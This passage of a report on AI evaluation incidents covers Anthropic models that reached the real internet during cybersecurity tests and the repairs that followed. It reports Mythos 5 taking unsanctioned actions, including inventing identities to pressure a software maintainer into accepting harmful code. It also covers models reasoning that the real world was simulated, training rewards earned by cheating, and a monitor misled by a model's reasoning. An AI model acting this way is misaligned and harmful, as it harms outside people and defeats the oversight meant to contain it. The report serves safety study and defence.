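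The research model did investigate. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had counted 31%. Much later it recognized a real company's name and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought a new and independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

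1 − 0.945¹⁰ = 0.43

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of that remaining engagement was only reading. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This model's behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 version never questioned its permission either.

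### Operational failure or misaligned behavior

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. On this reading, the models had false information and acted on it more or less as intended. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped by itself. By September, it had identified two forms of misaligned behavior: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

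The operational reading explains how the harm became possible, and Anthropic still thinks a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But it doesn't explain what happened in AISI's tests, where internet access was intentional. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. In some runs, an error in AISI's prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but it also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

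*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but less often. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's later reading is therefore much better supported than its first. The case for the later reading is weaker for the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times and which Anthropic has not studied in the same depth.

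Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and language models graded most of the replays. In September the company signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different document and relies on that document alone.

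### Searching old transcripts

In its July review, Anthropic also assumed, without checking, that it had gathered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which made up the three incidents, but that total could not show whether any runs were missing. An AI agent that helped search for the relevant transcripts had missed a group of them, which contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR.

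Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding four known cases again is a weak test of a search. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The reviewer can also be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also based on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled it. With Mythos 5's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this transcript, but it might miss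 a run with equally persuasive reasoning and less obvious damage.

Other testers have searched their records too. AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Flawed training environments

Anthropic had already found that it was training models in environments it had not properly checked. In these environments, models practice on tasks that are scored automatically, and by spring 2026 the company was producing them faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated each flagged environment only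 after repairing it and reviewing it again. Anthropic admits that its wider effort to tighten security that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments.

Flawed training environments may also have contributed to the models' behavior. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. This happened mostly in computer tasks, some of which had no solution. The surroundings really were simulated in training, but the same conclusion became false and dangerous after the distribution shift to the open internet. Anthropic found no single cause, however, and this behavior became less common as Mythos 5's training went on.

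The company also regrets leaving a few training environments out of the final version of Mythos 5. These environments reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but the company suspected that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such environments scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

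Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the problem. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. In a new simulated test like this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. They were correct, so the test can't show how they would act on the real internet.

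### Repairs

Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, and follows them itself:

- **Verify isolation before every evaluation.** By default, the environment may connect only to the model itself. Before testing starts, the model also tries to break out, under close supervision and without internet access.
- **Confirm that the task is solvable.** A model whose target is offline tends to look for another.
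- **Word limits as instructions.** The prompt should say "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access".
- **Monitor in real time.** If a run goes outside its permitted scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

The first of these would have prevented all four incidents. AISI (2026) likewise concludes from its own case that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

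The change of wording matters because a claim about the environment can become false, and a model that discovers this learns nothing about what it is allowed to do. An instruction applies whether or not the network is sealed, though it may have less effect as a run gets longer. In replays of a run with 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before it acted, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These reminders came after the model had already gone off course, so an instruction at the start might work better, but Anthropic has not published a test of that.

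Monitors for these tests have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, but they react to the exercise's instructions before the model has done anything, so no test could run with them on. Anthropic also tried the monitor from its coding product, Claude Code, which blocks individual actions and lets the model continue. That monitor would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. The new monitors therefore receive a description of what each exercise permits. Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, though it already knew what to look for when it built them. They also end the run instead of blocking a single action, which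 is safer because Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar.
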